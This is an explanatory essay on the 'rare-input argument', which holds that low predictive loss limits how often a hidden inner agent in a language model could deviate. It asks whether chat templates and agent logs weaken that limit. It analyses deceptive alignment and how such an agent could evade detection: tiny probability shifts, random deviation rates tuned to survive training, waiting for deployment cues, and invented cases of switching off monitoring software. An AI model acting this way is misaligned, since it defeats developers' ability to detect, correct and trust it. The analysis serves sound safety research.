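# Do unfamiliar deployment formats weaken the rare-input argument about inner agents in predictive models?

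## What is the rare-input argument?

The rare-input argument is an argument in AI safety about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It holds that if a model contained a hidden process with goals of its own, the way the model was trained would limit how often that process could act on them. Pretraining favours accurate prediction of text, so a hidden process could spoil the predictions only on inputs that seldom appear in training. The difficulty is that most of the text a model learns from is ordinary writing, while much of the text it receives in use comes in chat templates and logs of software commands.

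### Prediction and its loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Developers begin with pretraining, which trains the model to predict how documents continue. The documents include books, news articles, code and forum conversations, as Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains in *The persona selection model*. Any model that learns to give probabilities to what comes next in its data is a predictor.

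Predictive loss measures how badly a model predicts data. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the predictive loss is the average over the data. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one quarter gives 2, and one in a thousand gives about 10.

Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because text is not completely predictable. Suppose a file records the tosses of a fair coin. The best prediction gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, and its loss is 1 bit per toss. A model that puts 90% on heads has a loss of 0.15 bits when heads comes up and 3.32 bits when tails does, which averages 1.74. The 0.74 bits above the minimum are its excess loss. Likewise, a model of text has excess loss on average whenever its probabilities for the next token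 differ from the true ones.

Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, billions of numbers, to lower the loss. Nobody writes the resulting program, and researchers can so far understand only parts of it.

### Inner agents and deceptive alignment

An inner agent is a goal-directed process that arises inside a trained model and can affect its output. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the idea its first full treatment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They used the term "mesa-optimizer" for a learned model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some objective. They warned against picturing a separate agent inside the network, since in their usage the network as a whole carries out the search. "Inner agent" is a looser term that also covers a process occupying only part of the model.

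Hubinger and colleagues suggested that training a model only to predict might produce an inner agent partly because people wrote the data. People pursue goals, so a model that predicts them well may need machinery for reasoning about goals, which it could also use for its own ends. Another reason is the variety of situations the model has to handle. Let P be the total optimisation effort that training applies, N the number of different situations, x the amount of searching the model does for itself in each situation, and f(x) the effort training needs to produce a model that can search that much. Each situation then gets (P − f(x))/N + x. As N grows, training's share per situation shrinks towards zero while x stays the same, which favours a model that searches for itself. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model, but N is large for web text, which is about as varied a task as any machine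 has been given.

None of this makes an inner agent the likely outcome. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) listed several things a capable language model might be internally, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator of many different humans, and "a deceptive agent trying to gain power in the world". They also thought prediction was the easiest objective to instil faithfully because it is so simple.

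The most relevant entry on that list is deceptive alignment, in which an inner agent behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later. The 2019 paper illustrates it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The training objective is for the robot to reach corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and training can correct the robot only during the first two. If it goes to B in the first run, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs and B in the rest, it reaches B three times. For a predictor, corner A corresponds to the best prediction and corner B to whatever output would serve the inner agent's goal.

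Hubinger and colleagues proposed three conditions, all of them necessary:

- The inner agent has an objective that extends across parameter updates, so that it has a stake in what the model does after training has changed it.
- It can model the fact that training selects it according to some objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, either because training ends or because of something it does itself.

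If any of these fails, the agent has no reason to wait, so it will either deviate during training, where the deviation shows up in the loss, or not deviate at all.

The lasting objective is the hardest of the three to account for in a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues thought such an objective most plausible where training encourages it, for instance where a task requires planning across episodes. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* points out that pretraining doesn't do this. The model's guess at one token doesn't affect how the next is scored, so training doesn't reward it for sacrificing accuracy now to gain something later. This is a good reason to doubt that pretraining creates long-term goals directly, but it is less relevant to the worry that a model picks up goal-directed machinery by learning to predict people who have such goals. A predictor can easily learn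 how it is trained, since the web is full of text about how developers train language models.

A chatbot can lie without being deceptively aligned. The forum post *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* distinguishes the two and describes deceptive alignment as a matter of motive. A deceptively aligned AI might produce low-loss outputs because they minimise the changes that further training makes to its inclinations. Its outputs during training could be entirely accurate.

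### The argument in steps

A deviation is an output that the inner agent chooses to serve its own goal, in place of the best prediction. The trigger set is the set of inputs on which the agent would deviate.

1. Pretraining scores the model by predictive loss on an enormous sample of text and adjusts the parameters to lower that loss.
2. The best prediction has the lowest average loss, so an inner agent that deviates on some kind of input pays excess loss there.
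3. Training therefore pushes against deviation on any kind of input that is common in the data. The push may dismantle the agent or change its goal. It may also leave the goal alone and only teach the agent to behave on such inputs.
4. If an inner agent is still present when training ends with a low loss, it must predict well on nearly all training inputs.
5. Its trigger set can therefore make up only a small share of the training data. The upper limit on that share is the rare-input bound, and it falls as the excess loss falls or as each deviation costs more.

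Step 3 is the most open to attack. Hubinger and colleagues noted that gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a model's parameters, changes them only slightly in response to any one mistake, and that a correction might improve the agent's planning until it stops making detectable mistakes. The conclusion still holds, because steps 4 and 5 require only that the model has a low loss on training text, however it achieved that. But the objection does weaken any hope that training removes the agent.

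The argument also does not show that a surviving agent would be harmless. A competent one would deviate extremely rarely anyway. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post about learning safely by imitation, one participant estimated that a competent treacherous model's rate of deviation would be below one over the feasible length of training, and probably far below, so we would not expect even one deviation during training. If the rate were one input in ten billion, a service handling a billion requests a day would meet such an input about every ten days, provided its requests resembled the training data.

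The argument does not cover two kinds of bad output. One is a mistake made from lack of knowledge. The other is an accurate prediction of something nasty. If the text so far is a thriller in which an AI plots against its makers, the best continuation contains more plotting, so a model that writes it is predicting well. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Scientist AI*. They write that a model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but can easily become so through instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or the software that developers build around it.

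The rare-input argument is that if a model contains an inner agent and has low loss, then the inputs that trigger the agent are rare in the training data. Accepting this doesn't require believing that such an agent exists, just as an engineer can calculate how large a crack an inspection could miss without believing that the beam is cracked. It is an open question whether today's assistants contain an inner agent. Anthropic is confident that an assistant's behaviour owes much to a character that the model simulates, but is less sure whether later training also gives the model goals and agency apart from that character.

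### What an unfamiliar format looks like

Deployment formats matter here because the argument depends on requests resembling the training data. A deployment format is the layout in which a model receives input once deployed. The samples below are invented, and the chat template's special markers are written out in words.

| Format | Sample input | A good continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | "For a soft yolk, lower the eggs into simmering water and leave them for six minutes. For a hard yolk," | "give them ten." |
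| Chat template | A marker that opens the system's turn; "You are a helpful assistant."; a marker that opens the user's turn; "How long do I boil an egg for a hard yolk?"; a marker that opens the assistant's turn | "About ten minutes." |
| Agent log | "Task: make the failing test pass. Command: run all tests. Output: 41 passed, 1 failed; test_leap_year expected 29, got 28. Next command:" | A command that opens the file with the calendar code |

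The first two rows call for the same fact, the boiling time for a hard yolk, and differ only in format. The model also does the same thing mechanically in both, since developers build assistants, as Anthropic describes it, by having a language model complete the assistant's turns in a dialogue. The agent log is more unusual. Its pieces resemble bug reports and terminal sessions that people post online, but long alternations between a model's commands and a machine's output hardly existed as a kind of document before agents did.

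Such formats are rare in pretraining text but not absent. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* reports that some companies save the answers and reasoning traces from checkable problems a model solved, and mix them into the pretraining data of later models. Almost every assistant also goes through post-training, which uses example answers and reinforcement learning to turn a predictor into an assistant, and by the end the chat template is familiar. However, reinforcement learning scores outputs by reward instead of predictive loss. *Goals Without Authors*, from LawZero, the research group developing the Scientist AI, describes a trade-off in which post-training pushes the model away from faithfully predicting human text and towards acting as a coherent agent. Step 2 of the argument doesn't hold as written during reinforcement learning, because an output that departs from the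 best prediction can earn more reward. Familiarity from post-training therefore does not extend the rare-input bound to chat templates.

Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the inputs a model trained on and the inputs it receives in use. A move from web pages to agent logs is a large shift.

### The dispute

There are two possible answers to whether the shift matters to the argument. Both combine points from several authors who were mostly arguing about something else.

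On one view, an unfamiliar format does not in itself weaken the argument. The bound concerns the trigger set, and an input belongs to that set because the inner agent expects to gain something there. A question about eggs offers it nothing, with or without formatting markers. Hubinger and colleagues lend this view support by attributing the problem to an inner agent whose goal training never corrected, and treating the shift to deployment as an occasion that reveals the problem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a newer, similar argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue that serious harm takes many coordinated deviations, whether an inner optimiser or plain approximation error produces them, and that predictors with such a pattern are rare at every level of loss. They count dangerous predictors among possible predictors, whereas the rare-input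 bound counts dangerous inputs among training inputs. Their Predictor also estimates whether statements are true rather than guessing the next token, so their argument supports claims about ordinary language models only indirectly.

On the other view, a large enough shift makes any such bound impossible to check. The bound comes from low loss on web text and applies only there. If chat templates or agent logs were a small enough part of the training data, the trigger set could contain all of them without breaching the limit. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that if all you know about a model is that it was trained on a prediction task, you can do nothing safely with it, because its behaviour off the training distribution could be arbitrary. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) makes the milder point that models may behave unexpectedly on unfamiliar or very rare inputs. Testing the new format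 directly is the natural remedy, but it has limits. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) includes experiments on small trained transformers whose errors cluster in a narrow part of the input space. Random sampling had to cover at least 95% of that part to have a 95% chance of catching every model with errors there. Those models had no goals, and an agent that chose where to fail would hardly be easier to find.

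The 2021 forum discussion comes closest to debating this question directly, though neither party mentions chat templates or logs. One participant proposed training a predictor entirely on synthetic worlds, drawn from the same distribution as the world it would later face, so that it could not tell training from use. The other replied that any competitive system would have access to internet text, from which it could work out the year and much else about its situation. If that reply is right, an inner agent looking for signs of deployment would find them in ordinary text, and a new format would only add one more. How much the format would add is still disputed, since it depends on whether an agent's reasons to deviate lie in what an input makes possible or whether the layout alone could be reason enough.

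## What does low predictive loss limit, and on which inputs?

Low predictive loss limits how often a model can predict badly on text like its training data. Calculating how often an inner agent could deviate on such text requires the model's excess loss and the minimum loss that a deviation adds.

### From excess loss to a share of tokens

The inputs here are contexts. A context is all the text that comes before a given token, so a corpus of ten trillion tokens supplies ten trillion inputs. At each one, let p be the true probabilities for the next token and q the model's probabilities. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, start from a standard formula that splits the loss in two:

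predictive loss = average of H(p) + average of KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy, the loss of the best possible prediction at that context. It depends on the text, not the model. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using q in place of p. It is the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible next tokens. For the coin and the model that puts 90% on heads, this gives ½ log(0.5/0.9) + ½ log(0.5/0.1), which is the 0.74 bits of excess loss found earlier. The model's overall excess loss is the average of the KL term over all training contexts.

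Suppose that every context in the trigger set costs the model at least k. The other contexts cost zero or more, because a KL divergence is never negative. The excess loss is therefore at least k times the share of contexts in the trigger set, and dividing by k gives the rare-input bound:

share of training tokens in the trigger set ≤ excess loss / k

The derivation works because no model can have a lower average loss than the true probabilities. If one could, its gains on some texts could offset large deviations on others, and a low average loss would not rule those deviations out.

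The bound also attributes all of the excess loss to the agent. Every real model makes ordinary prediction errors, which account for some of the excess, so the true share must be lower than the bound by an unknown amount.

### A worked example

A nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm, equal to about 1.44 bits. Suppose a model has an excess loss of 0.001 nats per token, and the next token is nearly certain, like the bracket that closes a line of code. An inner agent that favors a different token gives the bracket a probability of only 1%. This adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats, to the loss on that token. Since 0.001 / 4.6 is about 0.00022, at most about 2.2 tokens in 10,000 can be deviations of this kind.

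In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that small share still allows about 2 billion deviations. Real corpora are about this size. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, puts the model's pretraining data at roughly 12.5 trillion tokens, which would allow 2.7 billion deviations.

The limit applies to the corpus as a whole, and the agent's deviations need not be spread evenly. In text that makes up 1% of the corpus, as many as 2.2% of tokens could be deviations. If a format supplies fewer than 2.2 of every 10,000 tokens in the corpus, all of its tokens could be deviations.

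### Less than once per corpus

A deceptively aligned agent would not use an allowance of 2 billion deviations, because it is trying to avoid correction and would want to get through training without deviating at all. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that means a deviation rate below about one in 10 trillion, which is 2 billion times stricter than the rare-input bound.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed this stricter limit in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He was objecting to the idea that treacherous models would be detectable because they would all err at the same tempting moments. His limit depends on what a capable agent would want, while the rare-input bound follows from arithmetic and holds for any model, regardless of its capability.

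Low loss is therefore good evidence against an inner agent that deviates often, but almost no evidence against one that deviates very rarely. An agent that deviated on 1% of ordinary text would add 0.046 nats to the average loss, 46 times the entire excess in the example, so a low loss rules it out. An agent that deviated only once in the whole corpus would add less than a trillionth of a nat, which no measurement of average loss could detect.

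An agent could probably make more than one mistake per corpus and still survive training. Gradient descent corrects any one mistake only slightly, so an agent that made a few dozen mistakes in 10 trillion tokens might well keep its goal.

### The unknown entropy of text

Developers can measure a model's predictive loss but not how much of it is excess, because nobody knows the entropy of human writing. The total loss is far larger than 0.001 nats. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats per token for a language model on the paper's test texts. The only lower limit on entropy we know for certain is zero, so in principle all 2.56 nats could be excess. The rare-input bound would then allow 56% of tokens to be deviations.

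Using a language model to measure the entropy doesn't solve this, because a model's loss can't fall below the entropy of the text. The loss therefore gives an upper limit on entropy, but an upper limit on excess loss requires a lower limit on entropy.

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) gave four models passages of web text and measured the loss per character as the context grew. The loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, although one model did seem to reach a plateau on poetry. Scheibner and colleagues consider the web result consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero. In three of the four models, the average uncertainty in the model's predictions closely matched its loss. A perfect predictor would show the same match, but they point out that this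 isn't the only explanation. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give an example of a terrible predictor that would pass the same test, one that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency.

Even the true probabilities are in some doubt. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares two formulas for how loss falls as models grow, one that puts the lowest possible loss on code well above zero and one that puts it close to zero. The paper argues that zero is plausible for any finite corpus, since nearly every long context occurs in it only once and so has only one next token. If so, almost all of a model's loss is excess. But the rare-input argument needs p to describe how people write, with the corpus as a sample of their writing, and we have no way to look up that distribution.

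Researchers usually estimate the entropy by training models of several sizes and fitting a curve in which loss equals a fixed floor plus a term that shrinks as the model grows. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put the floor for recent web text at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. Their test texts had about 4.7 bytes per token, so the range is about 0.35 nats per token wide, which is 350 times the excess loss in the worked example.

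Even that range may be too narrow. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, showed that curves which fit the same measurements almost equally well can give very different predictions for larger models. On made-up data, two curves whose fitting error was within 1% of the best possible differed 75-fold in the computing power they predicted was needed to reach a given loss. For four sets of measurements from earlier research, they also found curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's, and the predictions of those curves differed by factors of 14 to 146. The floor comes from such a fit, so it is a guess about models that nobody has trained.

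If we accept the central estimate anyway, the worked example is generous. The results from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues imply a loss of about 0.42 nats per byte for Qwen2.5-32B, an openly released model from 2024. That is 0.10 above the floor, or roughly 0.5 nats per token, so the rare-input bound allows about one token in ten to be a deviation. In the trend fitted to that model's family, ten times as many parameters cut the excess by about 40%, so reaching an excess of 0.001 nats per token would take about a trillion times as many. This is a poor forecast, because newer models also improve through better data and training methods, but it shows how far 0.001 is from any excess researchers have measured.

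In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) consider it computationally infeasible at present to estimate entropy accurately with ordinary language models, and they propose a different model design that estimates it token by token. Comparing two models is much easier, because on the same text the entropy cancels out and the difference in their losses equals the difference in their excess losses. If one model's loss is 0.05 nats lower than another's, a developer knows that the worse model has at least 0.05 nats of excess loss, but the excess loss of the best model remains unknown.

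### Small shifts of probability

The deviations so far remove almost all of the expected token's probability, but an agent could make a smaller change. Suppose it multiplies all the true probabilities by the same fraction and gives the remaining probability to a token of its choice that would otherwise hardly ever appear. This raises the expected loss by minus the natural logarithm of that fraction, however uncertain the text was. The table applies the bound with an excess loss of 0.001 nats.

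| Probability left for the expected text | Cost per deviation (nats) | Most tokens in the trigger set, per 10,000 | Tokens the agent would actually change, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 14 | 7.2 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 995 | 10 |

The last column assumes that the model generates text by sampling from its own probabilities, in contexts like those of training. An agent that shifts only 1% of the probability changes the sampled token in about one of every hundred attempts. But each attempt adds just 0.01 nats of loss, so the bound allows attempts on a tenth of all tokens, and the trigger set is no longer rare. In total, this agent changes almost five times as many tokens as one that shifts 99%.

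Favouring a token that was already plausible adds even less loss. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, a shift to 52% and 48% adds 0.0008 nats. An agent could make that shift at every evenly balanced choice in the corpus without using up the excess loss. The added loss grows with the square of the shift, so halving the shift cuts it to a quarter. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that with an excess of 0.001 nats per token, the probability moved per token can average at most a little over 2%. In the 2021 forum discussion, Christiano made a related point about imitating people. Because people's choices are partly random, treacherous behaviour could consist of small shifts in probability, and he expected that catching it would take correspondingly more human checking.

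A two-point shift in a single answer is trivial, but the same shift across a billion answers about a product or a candidate might not be. The more worrying case depends on the model reading its own output in use. During pretraining, by contrast, a context always continues with what the document's author wrote, whatever the model predicted.

An agent could assign 0.1% probability at every step to some token that never belongs there. This would add 0.001 nats per token to the loss, exactly the excess in the example. When the model generates its own text, it eventually samples such a token, and from then on the context resembles nothing in the training data, so training never penalized what the agent does next. The chance of sampling at least one such token in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The agent could therefore in principle take over most of the longer answers of a model with very low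 loss.

Anyone who read a few of those answers would notice. But if the agent gave the token a probability of one in a billion, the added loss would be a billionth of a nat, and a tester would have to read about a billion tokens of the model's output to see it once.

### Deviating at random

An agent that deviates at random in this way doesn't need to recognise an opportunity. Its trigger set contains every input, and it deviates on each with a tiny probability.

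Hubinger and colleagues described the idea in 2019 with a variant of their robot example in which the robot can't tell which of its five runs it is in. The best it can do is go to its own corner, B, with some fixed probability p on every run. If it reveals itself in training, it still gets one visit to B. If it gets through both training runs, it gets 3p visits on average. The expected total is 1 − (1 − p)² + 3p(1 − p)². They give the best value of p as about 0.61. The formula peaks at 5/9, or about 0.56, but with either value the robot does best by sometimes going to B. They added that an agent might also wait for opportunities so good, and so rare, that they would be unlikely to come up in training.

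The robot gambles heavily because training takes up two of its five runs. A language model faces trillions of training inputs and perhaps many times more in use. Suppose there are N inputs in training and M in use, the agent deviates at a constant rate r, and a single deviation in training would eliminate it. The expected number of deviations in use is then M × r × (1 − r)ᴺ, which is largest when r is about 1/N, or on average once per corpus. An agent that deviates at that rate has a 37% chance of getting through training, while one that deviates once per ten corpora has a 90% chance.

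The gamble can be even safer for a predictor. Ordinary pretraining doesn't sample tokens from the model, so an agent that relies on random sampling never acts there. It only gives its chosen token a tiny probability at each step. If that probability is one in 100 trillion, it adds about a hundred-trillionth of a nat to the loss, so training pushes against it only very weakly.

Such a low rate is dangerous because deployment is long. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* repeated the argument in 2024, citing Hubinger and colleagues. It notes that an AI system typically spends longer in use than in training, so a constant chance of catastrophic action could be too low to show up in training but still high enough to make such an action likely eventually. This holds even if no input reveals whether training is over.

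According to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, other companies' software sends nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's models, or 10 trillion in a little over five hours. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) reports that a single model handled 100 trillion tokens in its first three weeks. These totals include both the text customers send and the text the models write, but an agent can act only through what the model writes. If the models write a tenth of Google's traffic, they produce 10 trillion tokens about every two days. At that rate, an agent present in all of them that deviated on average once per 100 trillion tokens would deviate about once every three weeks, even though it would have a 90% chance of never deviating over a pretraining corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

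## Why might a new format leave the limit intact?

An agent that deviates at random ignores its input, so a new format would not change its behavior. Format can matter only to an agent that chooses when to deviate. On one view it matters little even then, because such an agent looks for a chance to gain something, and the layout of a chat template or a log doesn't provide one.

### When deviating pays

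A simple model of the agent's choice has three quantities. Let t be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that training will correct it for deviating. Let G be what the agent gains if the deviation succeeds, and L what it loses if training changes its goal. Deviating pays when

(1 − t) × G > t × L

A question about boiling eggs has a G of zero, so no value of t makes a deviation worthwhile. When L is a thousand times G, the agent deviates only if it puts the chance of correction below about one in a thousand, but when G is a thousand times L, it deviates even if it thinks correction is 99% likely. A strange layout could lower t if the agent took it as a sign that training was over, which is the other side's main worry, but it would not raise G.

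None of the three conditions for deceptive alignment concerns the form of the input. One is that the agent expects the threat of modification to end, and Hubinger and colleagues stressed in 2019 that this expectation need not be true. An agent could therefore deviate because a format misled it into thinking the threat had ended, but the direct cause would be that mistaken belief.

In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger counted a model that keeps learning in use as still in training until it could take a catastrophic action too fast for its developers' feedback to correct. This definition of deployment doesn't depend on format. By it, a service that answers cookery questions through a chat template is still in training, while a model that drafts plain emails for the control room of a power station might not be.

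### Four cases

The examples below are invented. The agent in them wants to escape its developers' control.

| | Nothing to gain | Something to gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar format** | A recipe page that breaks off before the boiling time for a hard yolk | An email thread in which a manager wants a draft reply on whether to switch off the software that monitors the model |
| **Unfamiliar format** | An agent log with one failing leap-year test, waiting for the next command | An agent log in which the next command could switch off that monitoring software |

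The agent completes the recipe and opens the calendar code because it gains nothing by doing anything else. It may deviate in the email or in the log about monitoring if it thinks correction is unlikely enough. Novelty is not sufficient for deviation, because the leap-year log is just as unfamiliar as the monitoring log and the agent does not deviate there. Novelty is not necessary either, because the agent may deviate in the email, which is familiar.

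Hubinger and colleagues' example of a cue, the prime factors of RSA-2048, could appear in any format. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody had been able to factor when they wrote, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. An agent able to do the multiplication could treat a correct pair as evidence that its training lay in the past, even if the pair appeared in an ordinary newspaper article. They also listed running for longer and having more memories than in training. Rewriting the whole pretraining corpus as chat transcripts and agent logs would make those formats familiar, but all of these differences would remain.

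An experiment by the AI researcher Owain Evans produced something similar without an inner agent. Qureshi, summarising an interview with him, describes a model that Evans trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal ones. The model usually behaved normally, but its misalignment tended to return on prompts that resembled the harmful examples. The cue was the subject of the prompt, which can come up in any format. However, the model learned the behaviour directly from its examples, and nothing suggests that it was waiting for a chance to misbehave.

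The table assumes that the agent's goal concerns the world. An agent whose goal was to fill agent logs with nonsense would treat every log as an opportunity, and low loss on text without logs could not rule it out. It is hard to see why pretraining would produce such a goal, so this is more a gap in the argument than a likely danger.

### Errors and chosen deviations

Models make mistakes on formats they have rarely seen. Given an agent log, a pretrained model might write an explanation where a command belongs, or write the command and then make up its output. These mistakes raise the loss on logs, but they aren't chosen deviations, in which an inner agent could have made the better prediction but preferred another output.

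A model can also knowingly give a wrong output without deviating from prediction, if that output is the likely continuation. In Hubinger's talk, a model that has seen programmers repeatedly make the same mistake reproduces it, even if in some sense it knows how to write the function correctly.

We can't tell errors from chosen deviations by the loss in a new format alone. Suppose a model has an excess loss of 0.5 nats per token on agent logs. If each deviation adds 4.6 nats, the rare-input bound for logs allows deviations on 11% of tokens, yet ordinary errors could account for all of the excess. The pattern of failures is more informative. Ordinary errors should become less frequent once the model has seen some examples of the format, and they should favour no particular outcome. Chosen deviations would cluster where there was something to gain, while the model handled similar cases well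 when there was nothing to gain. A capable agent would know this too, and its deviations would be somewhat harder to detect in an unfamiliar format, where testers expect mistakes.

A misaligned agent can also behave well by mistake. Hubinger and colleagues described a cleaning robot that wants to minimise the amount of stuff that exists and wrongly believes that the dirt it collects is destroyed. It cleans properly until it learns otherwise. An unfamiliar input could end this kind of good behaviour, but only by containing a fact that reveals the mistake or by giving the agent more time to think.

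A developer who has ruled out inner agents still has to worry about harmful errors, such as a clumsy command that deletes a database.

### A world that ends with the next update

So far we have assumed that the agent knows enough to look for opportunities. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, doubt that an agent inside a predictor would get that far. They discuss imitation learners, which are models trained to predict what a person would do in a given context. A language model in pretraining is close to one. They start from the fact that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a model that did would be a very poor imitation of a human. They then answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would be dangerous anyway, including one about deceptive alignment.

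They object that the 2019 paper's examples, such as the robot on the grid, come from reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions change what happens next. They argue that an inner agent arises in a predictor only because it helps with prediction. To help, it needs some model of what its choices do, but the only effects that matter for prediction are those on the rest of the network's computation. That computation ends when the network outputs its probabilities, and training then adjusts the parameters. They conclude that the agent can take its world to be a short computation that receives information from outside and sends nothing back. It never sees the network affect the real world, so nothing in its experience contradicts this view.

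Cohen and Hutter's answer to a related argument suggests that a good predictor of human writing would need a more complicated model to work out its true position, even though it already knows a great deal about the Earth, including computers and language models. They say that this knowledge covers only what the computer actually does. To choose, an agent must also judge what would happen if it did something else, so it needs a rule that connects each possible choice to a different course of events. Even a complete description of the planet doesn't contain that rule. Adding it makes the agent's model more complicated, and an agent that only has to predict has no use for it.

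Cohen and Hutter don't discuss deployment formats, so applying their argument to them is an inference. An agent that expects its world to end with the next update has no later gain to wait for, whatever its input looks like, so G is zero everywhere. Such an agent would predict text in a chat template as it would any other text.

Agent logs put more strain on the argument, because a log shows commands the model wrote next to their results. The agent could still read the log as somebody else's document, since in pretraining every context was. The simplest test would be to deviate from honest prediction and see whether the deviation appeared later in the log. If an honest prediction gave some token a one-in-a-million chance, and the agent gave it 99% and then saw it appear, the odds that its outputs shape its inputs would rise by a factor of nearly a million. But an agent that believes its outputs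 have no effect has no reason to try this. Cohen and Hutter make the same point about side channels, the accidental physical effects through which a computation might influence the outside world. Somebody has to be the first to exploit a side channel, and an agent that doesn't think it can affect the outside world won't look for one.

This is a good reason to expect the belief to persist, but it doesn't guarantee that it will. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that an agent might work out its situation from its input while running. In their example, a stock forecaster receives data on current AI technology and learns from it what kind of system it is.

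### An agent that only approves

Cohen and Hutter's other argument supposes that the agent does understand its position and has decided to wait. To get through training, a deceptive model must contain a part that works out what a person would write. The agent's only useful contribution is to run that part and pass on its answer, which they say a rock could do.

They expect training to replace the agent with a constant that always approves. A constant is simpler, and training methods tend to favour simpler solutions. Even without that preference, the agent's parameters would reduce the loss more if they did something useful, such as spotting exceptions. The agent can only approve or not approve, and training would tend to correct it for not approving. If it approves, training still computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust every parameter to lower the loss. A yes-or-no choice gives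 the agent almost no control over those adjustments, so it would degrade however well it behaved.

If training has gradually removed the agent by the end, we can again infer that no format can trigger it, which is a stronger conclusion than the rare-input bound. But training can distinguish the agent from a constant only on inputs in the corpus. If the corpus contains no agent logs, a component that approves everything on web text but does something else on agent logs has exactly the same loss as a constant. Any preference for the constant must then come from simplicity or from the gradual reuse of idle parameters.

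It is unclear how strong that pressure would be. If the agent already approves with near certainty on every training input, small changes to its parameters hardly affect the output, so the loss does little to change them. Hubinger and colleagues called this crystallisation. Once an agent cooperates fully, its goal has almost no influence on its outputs and is locked in, except for random drift and any implicit penalty on complexity or running time. They thought that on a complex task, watching for opportunities could add little to what the task already requires. Cohen and Hutter reply that their argument applies even after crystallisation. The disagreement is therefore about whether drift and a preference for simplicity would erase an idle component before training ended. Neither paper estimates how quickly that would happen.

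Cohen had defended a related claim in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. A treacherous model has to compute the truth and then decide when to betray, so he thought the part that computes the truth must be simpler than the whole. Another participant replied that a part can be more complicated than the whole that contains it, because a short program can write a long program and then run it. If an agent's reasoning were the most compact way to imitate a person accurately, removing the agent could make the program longer. The obvious answer is to keep the reasoning and remove the treachery. The other participant said that if this worked, the simplest model would be safe and inner alignment would need no further solution. Cohen said this was his main opinion, and that he thought about inner alignment in case it was wrong.

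Cohen and Hutter write that they have no "knockdown argument" here. Their reasoning depends on the network's architecture, and they have more trust in arguments that don't, because nobody knows exactly what future AI will look like. The agent could overlap with the part of the network that imitates if the network feeds results back into itself (recurrence) or if its parts share parameters. They compare this case to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If its developers stop training it on recordings, it gets worse at naming artists as picture training takes over the shared parameters. Similarly, they expect the network to get worse at deciding whether to imitate as it gets better at imitating.

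An inner agent may well usually share machinery with prediction, since predicting people probably takes planning machinery that an agent could also use. Prediction would use that machinery constantly, so training would not erode it. Only the small switch that directs it toward the model's own goals would be idle, which leaves training less to remove than if the whole agent were idle.

### The premise of broad generalisation

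The view that only the trigger set matters also assumes that each input in the new format has a counterpart in ordinary text on which the model would make the same decision about deviating. The rare-input bound doesn't establish this. If a question about eggs inside a chat template leads to the same decision as that question on a forum, the template's markers add nothing to the trigger set. The counterparts must also be about as common in training as the requests are in use. If users asked about monitoring software a hundred times as often as the training text raised the subject, the limit for those requests would be a hundred times looser, even if the format made no difference.

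One reason to believe the premise is that a model needs extra machinery to treat a format specially. Cohen and Hutter make a similar point against a different argument. They think it would be "curiously cumbersome" for a predictor, which has to fit all its data, to imitate people in most contexts and pursue some goal optimally in a few special ones. This counts against a model with a separate policy for chat templates, but less against an agent whose single rule is to deviate when that serves its goal, since that rule already covers every format. If computation carries over broadly, a hidden agent carries over along with honest prediction. That is compatible with the view, which claims only that the new layout doesn't make the agent deviate on more kinds of request.

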